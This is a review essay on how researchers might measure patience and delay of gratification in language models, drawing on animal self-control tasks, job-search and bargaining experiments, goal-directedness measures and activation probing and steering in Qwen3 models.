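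For the models, more mundane causes are at least as likely. The prompt gets longer at every step, and a small model may make more errors on long prompts. The model may also be completing a familiar story in which someone who has held out for a long time finally gives in. Or it may respond as if it has already won and can now eat. If it then writes "I eat the marshmallow", the program records that it gave in. Confusion about the rules appeared mainly in late failures, but only 218 failures were labelled as confusion, so this mistake can't explain many failures unless the labels missed most cases. Reading the late failures of Llama and Devstral would show how often it happened, and adding a third permitted answer, for claiming the two marshmallows, would prevent it.

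## Exchange and accumulation tests from animal research, and what a version for models needs

Researchers can't explain to a monkey that it will get more grapes if it waits, so they have to build a task it can learn by taking part. They then check that it has learned the rules before drawing conclusions about its patience. The main tasks differ in what the animal holds and can reach while it waits, and these differences greatly affect the results.

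### The exchange task

In an exchange task, the experimenter gives the animal a piece of food and shows it something better. The animal can eat the first piece at any moment, which ends the trial. If the animal still has the piece after a set delay, it can trade it for the better reward.

In *The effect of reward value on the performance of long-tailed macaques*, Stolla and Keupp (2024) followed up on their earlier tests of seven macaques for ManyPrimates, an international project that gives many primate species the same tests. Each monkey could trade one piece of grape for a larger amount, but the whole group made only one exchange, in 0.3 percent of trials. This was puzzling because the monkeys knew how to trade tokens for food and often tried to trade with researchers outside the tests.

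In one study, six macaques received either a piece of grape or a piece of bell pepper, which they liked less. They could exchange either one for three pieces of grape after a delay of 2, 4 or 8 seconds. They exchanged in 46.43 percent of trials when they held pepper and 7.41 percent when they held grape. Longer delays reduced the number of exchanges.

Stolla and Keupp suggest that holding a favourite food distracted the monkeys from the task. Three pieces of grape may also be a bigger improvement on pepper than on one piece of grape. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed another condition with less attractive food on both sides, which they left out because they had only six monkeys.

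Every session also began with two trials without a delay, and the monkeys exchanged pepper more often than grape in these trials too. At least part of the difference was therefore not caused by waiting. The monkeys found it hard to hand over a grape even when they would get three immediately.

In 140 of the 1,224 test trials, mostly those with pepper, the monkeys neither ate the food nor returned it. Stolla and Keupp excluded these trials from their main analysis. Scoring every trial as either a wait or a lapse would have hidden this behaviour.

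*Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* (Brucks, Petelle and colleagues, 2021) reports that other long-tailed macaques have waited up to 600 seconds in an exchange task. Those monkeys had much more training, which began with trading low-value food for high-value food. Miller and colleagues also warn that the longest recorded wait may come from one animal in a few trials. They propose reporting the average success at a short delay, such as two seconds, when the whole group is still taking part.

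Some researchers replace the food the animal holds with a token it can't eat. In *Economic Decision-Making in Parrots*, Krasheninnikova, Höner and colleagues (2018) trained parrots of four species to trade three kinds of token for dry corn, a sunflower seed or a piece of walnut, in rising order of value. 31 birds then chose between a piece of food and a token, with 20 trials for each of six pairings. For four of these pairings, the table shows how many birds made the better choice in at least 15 of the 20 trials.

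| Food offered | Token buys | Better choice | Great green macaws (9) | Blue-throated macaws (8) | Blue-headed macaws (8) | African greys (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Walnut | Token | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Seed | Corn | Food | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Seed | Seed | Food | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Walnut | Walnut | Food | 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Every bird looked patient when choosing between corn and a token it could exchange for a walnut. But when the choice was between that token and a walnut, most of the blue-headed macaws and greys failed to take the walnut reliably, although the token could only bring them the same food later. These birds turned down the corn token, so they hadn't simply learned to prefer tokens to food. Krasheninnikova and colleagues suggest that the walnut token had become valuable to them in itself. Only 11 of the 31 birds chose well in all six pairings. If the token had been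 the better option in every pairing, a fondness for tokens would have counted as self-control.

### The accumulation task

In an accumulation task, pieces of food arrive one at a time within the animal's reach. The supply stops as soon as the animal takes any, so the reward grows for as long as the animal leaves it alone. In an experiment by Michael Beran and Theodore Evans with four chimpanzees, included in a review by Miller and colleagues, chimpanzees waited for 36 items with as much as 17 seconds between items, or about ten minutes in total.

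In the marshmallow and exchange tasks, discounting alone can't explain why an animal would start to wait and then stop. In the accumulation task it can, because each new item adds proportionally less to the pile. Suppose an animal values a reward one item later at δ times its present value. With *n* items in front of it, it should wait for another only if

(*n* + 1) × δ > *n*, so *n* < δ / (1 − δ)

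With δ = 0.95, the limit is 19 items. An animal that stops there every time may be following a steady discount rate. If it stops after 4 items in one trial and 25 in the next, lapses of self-control are a more likely explanation. The average number of items can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to report how much the number varies.

Parrish, James and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Depletion Effect*, gave eight capuchin monkeys both an accumulation task and an exchange task to test whether using self-control in one left less for the next. They found no sign of this. In their comparison condition, which is useful for other purposes too, food accumulated at the same rate but out of reach, so the monkeys had to wait but had nothing to resist.

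The monkeys' scores on the two tasks were not significantly correlated. With eight animals, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Miller and colleagues found no significant correlation in crows and ravens either. It is therefore risky to treat a good score on one task as evidence of a general ability to wait.

In *Self-control depletion in tufted capuchin monkeys*, researchers gave five capuchins the accumulation task either just before their main daily meal, when they were presumably hungrier, or half an hour after it began. Parrish and colleagues report that the timing made no difference.

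### The rotating tray

Both tasks require the animal to work out an arrangement with the experimenter. In *Capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella) let lesser rewards pass them by*, Bramlett, Perdue and colleagues (2012) designed a task in which the animal can see the whole arrangement. Two pieces of food sit on a slowly turning disk, which brings one to the monkey before the other. The monkey may take only one piece.

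Eight capuchins first chose between a piece of carrot that arrived after 5 seconds and a piece of banana that arrived after 10. The test became harder over six phases. In the last, a piece of banana was within reach from the start, while a piece twice as large took 12.5 seconds to arrive. Five monkeys passed every phase. Two others had let carrot go by to get banana, but when both pieces were banana, they took the smaller one in all 20 trials, although the other was four times as large. Like the macaques with their grapes, these two waited only when the food they had to resist was less attractive.

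As a control, the larger piece came first in some trials of the last two phases. The monkeys took it all 68 times, so they hadn't just learned to take whatever came second. Every trial also lasted 60 seconds regardless of the monkey's choice, so taking the early piece didn't bring the next trial sooner. Otherwise, a monkey could have earned more food per hour by taking small rewards quickly, and doing so would not have been evidence of impatience.

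In this version, the monkey has nothing left to resist once the first piece has passed. Brucks and colleagues turned the task into a test of delay maintenance for 28 parrots by having a sunflower seed stop in front of the bird and stay there until a piece of walnut arrived 5 to 60 seconds later. The longest delay each bird managed averaged 29.4 seconds for African greys, 20 for great green macaws, 11.7 for blue-headed macaws and 8.3 for blue-throated macaws.

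When the walnut came first, the greys took it almost every time, so a general liking for delay can't explain why greys at the same research station had often passed up a walnut for a walnut token. The result supports the idea that the token itself attracted them.

### The hybrid task

The hybrid task combines delay choice with delay maintenance. The animal first chooses between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one. If it chooses the larger reward, the items arrive one by one within its reach, and eating any of them stops the supply.

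Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2013), in *The hybrid delay task*, tested 18 capuchins from two laboratories. The monkeys often chose the larger reward and then failed to wait for it, although they improved with experience. No discount rate can justify this behavior. For example, a monkey that turns down two pieces of food now for six that arrive one by one, then ends the delivery by eating the first, gets less food than it turned down and gets it no sooner.

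The monkeys' initial choice may have had little to do with the delay, because many animals find it hard not to reach for the larger of two amounts they can see. Bramlett and colleagues recount that capuchins often kept pointing at the larger amount even in a test where they had to point at the smaller one to receive the larger. If a test ends at the initial choice, a monkey that reaches for the larger amount will look patient even if it ignored the delay.

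Chimpanzees did better in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) can wait, when they choose to* (2014), where the animals that chose the larger reward could also wait through long delays while it accumulated. An apparently patient choice can therefore predict patient behaviour in one species but not in another, so researchers have to test the link.

*The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the hybrid task for 297 adults. Participants who chose the larger reward received one coin every 60 seconds, for up to 16 minutes per round, and could stop at any time. The score was the number of coins collected, which is a reasonable overall measure of patience. However, someone who takes the small reward immediately can score the same as someone who chooses the large one and gives up early.

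### What counts as self-control

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, argues that researchers use the term too loosely. He defines self-control as the ability to obtain a more valuable outcome instead of a less valuable one by tolerating a longer delay or making a greater effort. On this account, a test of self-control has to meet three conditions:

- The subject knows of at least two options and can get each through a different response.
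- Both options have some value, and the subject prefers one of them if all else is equal.
- Getting the preferred option has a cost, usually in time or effort.

Beran uses these conditions to criticise a well-known comparison of 567 animals from 36 species. In one of its tasks, the animal saw food inside a transparent cylinder and had to reach around to the open end instead of bumping into the front. The animal must suppress an impulse, but the task offers no smaller, sooner reward. Beran calls this behavioural inhibition, a broader category that includes self-control. He also accepts a reviewer's point that self-control can require more activity, as when someone works longer for more pay instead of leaving early.

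The marshmallow test meets all three conditions for a child, who gives up time to get the second treat. The step-by-step version that Bogdanov and colleagues gave to language-model agents arguably doesn't, because the agent gives up nothing by waiting. An agent that waits through all 20 steps has acted consistently, but it hasn't shown self-control on Beran's definition.

Researchers check that an animal prefers the larger reward with a pretest in which neither reward is delayed. De Petrillo, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, offered 39 lemurs a choice between a sixteenth and a half of a grape or peanut. They added a delay of 15 or 30 seconds only after checking that a lemur preferred the larger piece. The lemurs chose the larger piece less often as the delay grew.

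The pretest matters most when choices are close to even, because animals that can't tell the amounts apart would also choose about evenly. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, bonobos chose the larger reward in 55.3 percent of trials with a one-minute delay and 47.3 percent with a two-minute delay. Every animal had first passed a pretest on the amounts, which took the bonobos 1.67 days on average, so the near-even split probably reflects a trade-off between food and time.

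### The closest existing test of models

Researchers don't yet appear to have given a language model an exchange or accumulation test, at least in preprints from 2025 and 2026. The marshmallow experiments are the closest in form. A newer benchmark has no equivalent of the temptation of food in the hand, but it includes several of the controls used with animals.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), agents bought produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If the agent fails to deliver a full order, restaurants and caterers may order less in the following weeks, which the agent has to discover from its records. It can cover shortfalls with local purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, paying more now to keep later sales.

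Only three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, and a scripted expert made $10,795. Bansal and colleagues looked more closely at nine models, across 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 69 quarters (21.4 percent), the agent wrote that falling orders were linked to its own failed deliveries. In 12 (3.7 percent), it also extended protection to all six customers within three mornings of writing this.

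The 3.7 percent understates the models' performance, because an agent that protects its customers from the start has nothing to diagnose. A fairer measure is how often the agent acted promptly in the 69 quarters in which it made the diagnosis, which was 17 percent. That is still low, and it resembles the capuchins' results in the hybrid task. In both, a good first answer often didn't lead to the matching behaviour.

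The benchmark pairs each business with a control version that looks identical on the first day but in which customers don't react to shortfalls. Between days 14 and 88, Claude Fable 5.1 increased the share of orders it protected by 13.2 percentage points when customers reacted and by 25.6 points when they didn't. Without the control, the first increase could have been mistaken for learning from experience.

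However, the benchmark doesn't test delay of gratification, because an agent can do badly by misreading the records or forecasting demand poorly, even if it never prefers money now to more money later. A test of that preference has to be much simpler.

### A token test for language models

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn against two opposite mistakes. One is to miss an ability because the test doesn't suit the subject. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects until researchers found that the movable container used in the test was distracting them. The other is to credit a subject with an ability when it succeeds in some simpler way. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to its owner's unconscious cues. Voudouris and colleagues want experiments on AI to control for such alternative explanations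 and to take into account how the system works.

A test of models might meet those standards with the following design, whose numbers are invented. An agent holds a token. At any step, it can exchange the token for 1 point and then do other work that earns 0.2 points per step. If it instead keeps the token for *D* steps, it can exchange it for 4 points, but it can't do the other work while it waits. The instructions tell the agent to earn as many points as possible. This design leaves open whether points can tempt a system without appetite.

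Over those *D* steps, waiting earns 4 points and cashing in at the start earns 1 + 0.2*D*. Waiting therefore pays only if

*D* < (4 − 1) / 0.2 = 15

| Delay in steps | Points from waiting | Points from cashing in and working | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | Exchange |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | Wait |
| 15 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | Cash in |
| 25 | 4 | 6 | Cash in |

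If the agent faces delays of 5, 10, 20 and 25 steps once each, it earns 16 points by always waiting, 16 by always cashing in, and 19 by making the best choices. An agent that always waits because it has learned that patience is admirable therefore does no better than one that never waits, although it would get a perfect score in the marshmallow test for agents.

As with the rotating tray, all trials need to last the same amount of time. If the agent got a new token one step after cashing in the last one, it could earn a point per step by always cashing in immediately, and waiting would earn more only for delays shorter than four steps.

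The test needs a control with no delay, in which the agent should always exchange the token. If it doesn't, it may have misunderstood the rules or the answer format, and its behaviour at longer delays is weak evidence of its patience. Researchers should also vary the order and names of the options, as with the questions about money. Avoiding words such as "marshmallow" and "patience" would make it harder for a model to recognise a famous test.

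Varying the pay for other work shows whether the agent's switching point responds to the points it gives up by waiting. The break-even delay is 30 steps when the pay is 0.1 points per step, and 10 steps when it is 0.3. If the agent always switches too early, say at 10 steps when the pay is 0.2, it behaves as if it gave up 0.3 points per step. The extra 0.1 could be impatience or poor arithmetic. Asking the same model to calculate the totals in a separate conversation would help to tell which.

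**A test should score choosing and waiting separately.** Suppose one agent chooses to wait in 90 percent of the trials where waiting pays but completes only half of those waits, while another chooses to wait in 50 percent and completes 90 percent of them. The overall success rate would be the same for both, 45 percent of these trials, but the first agent has trouble with delay maintenance and the second with delay choice. The agent should therefore state its choice before the wait begins and then have to keep to it at every step.

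Giving up is sometimes the right choice, so the score for waiting has to depend on how much of the delay remains. Suppose the agent wrongly starts a 20-step wait. After 3 steps, cashing in and working for the other 17 earns 4.4 points, which beats the 4 points from continuing to wait. After 10 steps, the same switch earns only 3 points, so the agent should finish the wait. A count of abandoned waits would treat quitting after 3 steps, which is correct, the same as quitting after 10, which is a mistake.

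**Control for random errors.** Random errors can end a wait even if nothing tempts the agent. Parrish and colleagues' condition with food out of reach suggests a control in which the agent waits just as long and has the same number of possible answers, but the alternative to waiting earns nothing. If the agent chooses that alternative as often as it cashes in the token during an ordinary wait, there is no reason to attribute the early endings to temptation. The program should also record answers that neither keep nor cash in the token, as Stolla and Keupp did with the food that their monkeys neither ate nor returned.

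Animals learn these tasks through experience, while models usually read a description. In *Delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and young children*, Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2019) tested nine crows and 61 children with the rotating tray, and the two groups also learned the task differently. The crows needed 20 to 50 training trials, whereas the children heard the rules and saw a demonstration. The researchers acknowledge that such differences may have affected the results.

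Researchers can test the same model both with the rules stated and with the rules left for it to learn. In the learned version, the model would find out what the token is worth only by cashing it in or exchanging it. Some early trials would have to force it to wait, because a model that always cashes in would never discover the 4 points. A model that succeeds only when it reads the rules can apply a description but may not be able to learn from delayed rewards. Researchers would need to check whether it remembered the outcomes of earlier trials before concluding anything about its patience.

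## Patience inferred from games and searches that unfold over many rounds

A job seeker who turns down an offer gives up pay now for the chance of better pay later, so the lowest wage they will accept partly reflects their patience. Economists use decisions like this to estimate discount factors, and researchers have begun to do the same with language models. The method avoids the familiar wording of questionnaires about money, but it needs a theory that links the decision to patience, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that theory.

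### The lowest wage worth accepting

Suppose a searcher gets one job offer per round, equally likely to be any wage between 0 and 100. An accepted wage lasts for ever, and a round without a job pays nothing. If the searcher discounts by a factor δ per round, a job at wage *w* is worth

*w* + δ*w* + δ²*w* + … = *w* / (1 − δ)

The reservation wage, *R*, is the wage at which accepting and waiting are equally good. Someone who waits gets nothing this round. In the next round they either accept the new offer or keep searching, and searching is worth as much as a job that pays *R*. So waiting leads, one round later, to the equivalent of a job that pays *R* or the new offer, whichever is larger. With offers spread evenly from 0 to 100, the larger of the two averages 50 + *R*²/200, which gives

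*R* = δ × (50 + *R*²/200)

A searcher with δ = 0.9 should hold out for about 63, and one with δ = 0.5 for about 27. A researcher who observes *R* can turn the formula round to get δ:

δ = *R* / (50 + *R*²/200)

A searcher who accepts anything above 50 has an implied δ of 0.8, but "take any above-average offer" is also a simple rule that someone could follow without thinking about time. Varying the unemployment benefit helps distinguish the two. If each round without a job pays *b*, the formula becomes *R* = (1 − δ)*b* + δ(50 + *R*²/200). A searcher who follows the simple rule still accepts anything above 50, but the implied δ falls to 0.71 when the benefit is 20 and to 0.44 when it is 40. An implied δ that changes with the benefit is therefore a sign that the searcher is following a rule other than this formula.

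### Models looking for work

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) applied this theory, which the economist John McCall published in 1970, to eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In the prompt, the model is unemployed and receives a daily benefit, a job offer arrives each day, and an accepted wage is permanent. The prompt also includes the average and spread of the offers, a daily chance of dying, and one current offer to accept or reject. The researchers presented a range of wages one at a time and looked for the wage at which the model's answer changed, rather than having it search over a period of weeks.

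The researchers counted a reservation wage as real only if a switching point explained the answers better than a constant chance of accepting, the model accepted higher offers more often, and fewer than half the answers on each side of the switching point contradicted it. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer and rarely met these criteria. Gemma 3, the largest, nearly always met them. The researchers then tried to calculate the discount factor that would produce each reservation wage. Often no discount factor could, for example because the model accepted wages below its unemployment benefit.

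They also disguised the problem as the sale of an asset that pays a dividend, because many models had recognised McCall's theory. The table's last column shows how much higher or lower the estimated δ was with the job wording than with the asset wording.

| Model | Cases with a reservation wage | Of these, cases with a matching δ | Effect of job wording on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 874 | +0.24 |
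| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 736 | +0.46 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 626 | +0.15 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 700 | −0.38 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 324 | +0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 273 | 0.00 |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 186 | −0.52 |

The average δ was generally between 0.2 and 0.8. In the job version a round is a day, and someone with δ = 0.8 per day would value $1,000 in 30 days at $1.24 today. Cook and colleagues had expected models to be impatient, because developers train them to give a satisfying answer straight away. But the prompt included an instruction to maximise lifetime income, and a model following it would discount future pay only for the risk of dying. A very low δ therefore looks more like a failure to follow the instruction than a preference for early income.

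The estimates of δ also varied across cases, typically with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for any one model and wording. For Mistral Small 3.2 and all three versions of Phi 4, they fell when the benefit rose and rose when the average offer rose, as they would for a searcher who follows a rule of thumb and accepts any above-average offer. These results don't prove that the models used this rule, but they are evidence against a fixed discount factor.

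The chance of dying barely affected the reservation wage of most models, and OLMo 2's rose slightly when death was more likely. In the example with no benefit, raising the risk from 1 to 5 percent a round should lower the reservation wage of an otherwise perfectly patient searcher from 87 to 72. For a searcher with δ = 0.5, it should fall only from 26.5 to 25.3. The weak response could therefore come from extreme impatience or from ignoring the risk.

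Describing different people in the prompt also had almost no effect. Cook and colleagues suggest that the job wording made most models more patient because the models knew the theory, though the researchers allow for other explanations. Rewording the same problem produced a change of 0.46, more than half the range of the averages. The models were also small and dated from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones were more consistent, so the results may not hold for current leading models.

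### Not caring about the future and not looking at it

In a game where two players harvest a shared resource over five rounds, a model might take so much in the first round that the resource collapses. It could do this because it cares little about later rounds (discounting) or because it has not worked out what would happen in them (short planning).

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to separate a model's preferences from its decision errors. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits both. In a collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little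 together. The third game involves a shared resource. Each game also has a stated effect on the environment.

Their statistical model estimates how much the language model cares about its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then calculates the value of an action in two ways:

- With full planning, the value is the gain this round plus δ times the value of the best continuation.
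- With one-step planning, the value is the gain this round and nothing else.

A parameter ω (omega) is the chance that a decision uses one-step planning. The predicted probability of an action is then roughly

(1 − ω) × *P*(full planning) + ω × *P*(one-step planning)

Further parameters allow for noisy choices, random lapses and a tendency to repeat the previous action. If δ = 0, full planning and one-step planning give the same values, so a player who doesn't value future rewards can't be distinguished from one who doesn't plan for them. In less extreme cases, discounting and short planning can be told apart, because the effect of discounting depends on the size and delay of the later reward. The next table uses invented numbers to show this for a choice between 10 points now and a larger reward later.

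| Later reward | Waits if δ = 0.5 | Waits if it looks ahead half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points after 1 round | Never | 50% |
| 24 points after 1 round | Always | 50% |
| 24 points after 2 rounds | Never | 50% |
| 48 points after 2 rounds | Always | 50% |

Suppose one player discounts future rewards, another sometimes fails to look ahead, and both wait in half of all trials. The overall rate can't distinguish them. The discounter gives the same answer each time an offer is repeated, and its answer changes with the amount and the delay. The other player answers every offer inconsistently, but its choices don't depend on whether the wait lasts one round or two. To tell the two apart, researchers need to vary the offers and repeat some of them. Abels and colleagues did both, using 500 scenarios per game and repeating 100 of them ten times.

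Noise makes the separation harder, since a discounter that chooses erratically will also give mixed answers to the same offer. The games are also short, and a one-round game gives no information about δ or ω. When the choices don't determine these values, the estimates depend more on the starting assumptions, under which δ is fairly high (0.8 on average) and ω is low (0.2). Abels and colleagues caution that fitting everything together doesn't establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making.

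They published no fitted values of δ or ω for the three models, so the study offers a method for measuring patience in play but does not rank the models by it. Their full statistical model predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning and almost no noise. However, the simpler model left out all the extra parameters at once, so δ and ω may have contributed little to the improvement.

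On the paper's 15 choice questionnaires, some standard and some newly designed, all three models, with no persona, gave about equal weight to their own payoff and another person's. In the games, they gave the other person's payoff almost no weight. This gap remained in the final round, where there is no future to discount or plan for, so poor planning can't explain all of it. Estimates carried over better from one game to another than from the questionnaires to the games, especially for the weight on money and on the environment.

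None of the study's 15 tests measured time preference, so it applies to questionnaire discount rates only by analogy. If a model's stated concern for other people doesn't predict how it plays, its stated patience may not predict how long it waits. Testing that would require giving the same models a money questionnaire and a game with delayed rewards.

### Patience as an instruction

In both studies, the researchers had no independent measure of patience to check their estimates against. A study of bargaining comes closer to having one, because the researchers assigned each agent a discount factor and observed how the agent behaved.

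In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), one agent buys goods from another, and they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, but the seller doesn't. Each agent's prompt includes both agents' discount factors, and each agent's profit shrinks by its own factor with every round. The main experiment had 2,160 negotiations, in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself.

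In theory, the more patient side gets more, because the other side loses more by refusing. In the simplest version, where nobody has private information, a buyer who makes the first offer should receive a share of

(1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B × δ_S)

where δ_B and δ_S are the buyer's and the seller's discount factors. With 0.9 for the buyer and 0.4 for the seller, that is 94 percent. With the factors swapped, it is 16 percent. Liang and Xu's own predictions, in the table, allow for the private information and average over who goes first.

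| Assigned discount factors | Predicted buyer's share | Actual buyer's share | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% | 2.82 |
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% | 2.63 |

The agents responded in the right direction, but swapping the discount factors moved the split by only 31 percentage points instead of 78. All nine models shifted the result towards an equal division. A researcher who used the theory to infer patience from these splits would have judged the two sides to be much more alike than their instructions made them.

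The agents also took longer to agree than theory predicts, averaging 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 keeps only 16 percent of its profit if it settles in the third round, so it has a strong incentive to settle early. Pairs with one such agent did settle faster than pairs in which both factors were 0.9, which took 3.39 rounds, but they still took more than twice as long as predicted.

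Liang and Xu then removed discounting from both the prompt and the payoffs. Negotiations lengthened to 4.02 rounds, from 3.39 when both agents had a discount factor of 0.9, but the agents achieved almost the same share of the possible profit. With discounting, buyers had received an average of 40 percent of the profit when both agents used an OpenAI model, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The order of the providers was the same without discounting, so it can't just reflect how the models handle a stated discount factor.

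The result shows that much of the bargaining behaviour persists without any instruction about patience, and that the instruction mainly affects the pace of bargaining and the split of the profit. The four rounds do not measure the models' natural patience, though, because without a cost of delay the theory no longer determines when the agents should settle or how they should divide the profit.

A company that uses such an agent can also assign it a discount factor that differs from the company's own. For a company with a true factor of 0.9, Liang and Xu found that five of the nine models did better as buyers, on average, when the prompt gave a lower one. As sellers, all nine did best with the true value. The gains for buyers are probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best of three settings and measured the gain on the same negotiations. Some settings will look better by luck,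 and a gain calculated this way can never be negative.

### Able to continue, but stopping early

An agent in a long task can also get a poor result because it lacks the skill to get a better one. The simulated wholesale business that Bansal and colleagues built did not rule out this explanation. To tell a lack of skill from a preference for early gains, researchers need to measure skill separately.

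In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured the goal-directedness of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, defined as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to reach a given goal. In one task, an agent has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. For a 7.5-centimetre block, that is 0.75 centimetres, and averaging nine measurements reduces it to 0.25.

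In a separate task, the agent only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors there to simulate the tower it would build if it measured equally well in the main task. They then calculated

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16. It scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5 because it left some of its ability unused. A second model also averages 16 centimetres but can't measure well enough to do better, so it scores 1.

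Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. They could estimate heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025, and those models were much weaker than the ones available in late 2026.

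Discounting alone doesn't readily explain why measuring suffered in the larger task, even though taking the tower available now instead of a better one later looks like impatience. A model that discounted every extra step would have a reason to stop early in both tasks. A lack of persistence might explain the difference, as might a missing skill that the separate tasks didn't test, such as recognising that the tower depends on accurate heights.

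A more direct test of persistence has the agent build a tower of 15 blocks, which falls once it reaches a certain height. The agent can then give up or start again. Everitt and colleagues found that their main scores were consistent with other measures of this kind. They also considered counting how many measurements an agent takes before it stops, much as psychologists record how long people keep trying at a task with shrinking returns. But a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a long series of measurements may be a loop rather than persistence.

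## How delay is represented inside a model, and what steering it does

Questionnaires and games record only a model's answers. With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine the calculations that produce those answers. Two 2026 studies did this for choices between the short and long term, both using Qwen3 models.

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an activation, which a series of layers then adjusts. One part of each layer, attention, moves information between tokens, while the rest works on each token separately. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that followed list order in the deadline test, has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, and each activation contains 2,560 numbers.

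### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from two kinds of text, such as short-term and long-term answers, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two kinds. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

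Activation patching tests whether a model uses a representation to produce its answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the direction, to the activations while the model runs. Both studies calculated it as a difference between averages:

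direction = average for long-term answers − average for short-term answers

new activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards long-term answers and a negative α towards short-term ones. The size of α sets the strength of the push.

### Where a small model handles time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes on 300 pairs of answers that contain no time words. In one pair, an organisation can focus on troubleshooting or on building its capabilities. The best probe, at layer 26, sorted 119 of 120 test answers correctly (99.2 percent). Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and the original probe also worked on answers with explicit dates.

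The probe sorted about 80 percent of the answers correctly at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing, so it probably relies partly on word choice. It also read the last token of answers the researchers supplied, so its accuracy shows that the model's activations distinguish short-term from long-term text, but not which answer the model would choose.

The patching experiments did use the model's own choices. In one example, two prompts offer $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, and differ only in a sentence that sets an eight-month horizon. The model takes the $20,000 with that sentence and the $500,000 without it. Let *y* be the model's leaning towards the $20,000. The effect of copying activations from the deadline run into the other run is then

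recovery = (*y* after patching − *y* without deadline) / (*y* with deadline − *y* without deadline)

If *y* is −4 without the deadline, 4 with it and 2 after patching, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. When the researchers patched the token just before the choice, recovery rose from about 0.1 at layer 20 to about 1 at layer 24. Across 71 such pairs of prompts, attention at layer 24 had the largest effect of any single component.

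Two further methods estimated the effects of patching mathematically, without carrying it out. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that all four methods point to layers 17 to 35. This is only a loose localisation, since the range covers more than half the model and includes its final layers, where any choice has to turn into an answer. The agreement on layer 24 is more specific. But attention at layer 24 was also the most important attention component in a task that involved no preference, in which the model only had to say whether a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term.

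Most of the patching pairs also differed in their stated deadlines. In the ten pairs where neither prompt had a deadline, the effects were weaker and came mainly from attention at layers 21 and 22. Much of the mechanism that the researchers found therefore seems to process deadlines. In larger Qwen3 models, the attention effects peaked at a similar relative depth, but no single layer mattered as much.

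To see how the model represents different lengths of time, the researchers plotted its activations for 4,588 prompts, most with a time horizon between one second and five centuries. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The horizons lined up roughly in order of length, but the order reversed at some positions in the prompt. Some of these reversals may be artefacts, because the method doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive.

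The plots also suggest that the choice forms in the few fixed tokens that the chat format places between the user's message and the model's reply. At the token that closes the user's message, prompts that would lead to the sooner option overlapped with those that would lead to the later one. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant", they formed separate groups.

This evidence is only descriptive. At the next token, the groups were already separate at layer 0, but patching had little effect before about layer 19. The early separation therefore more likely reflects something in the prompt that correlates with the choice, such as the stated horizon, than a finished decision.

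### Steering the small model

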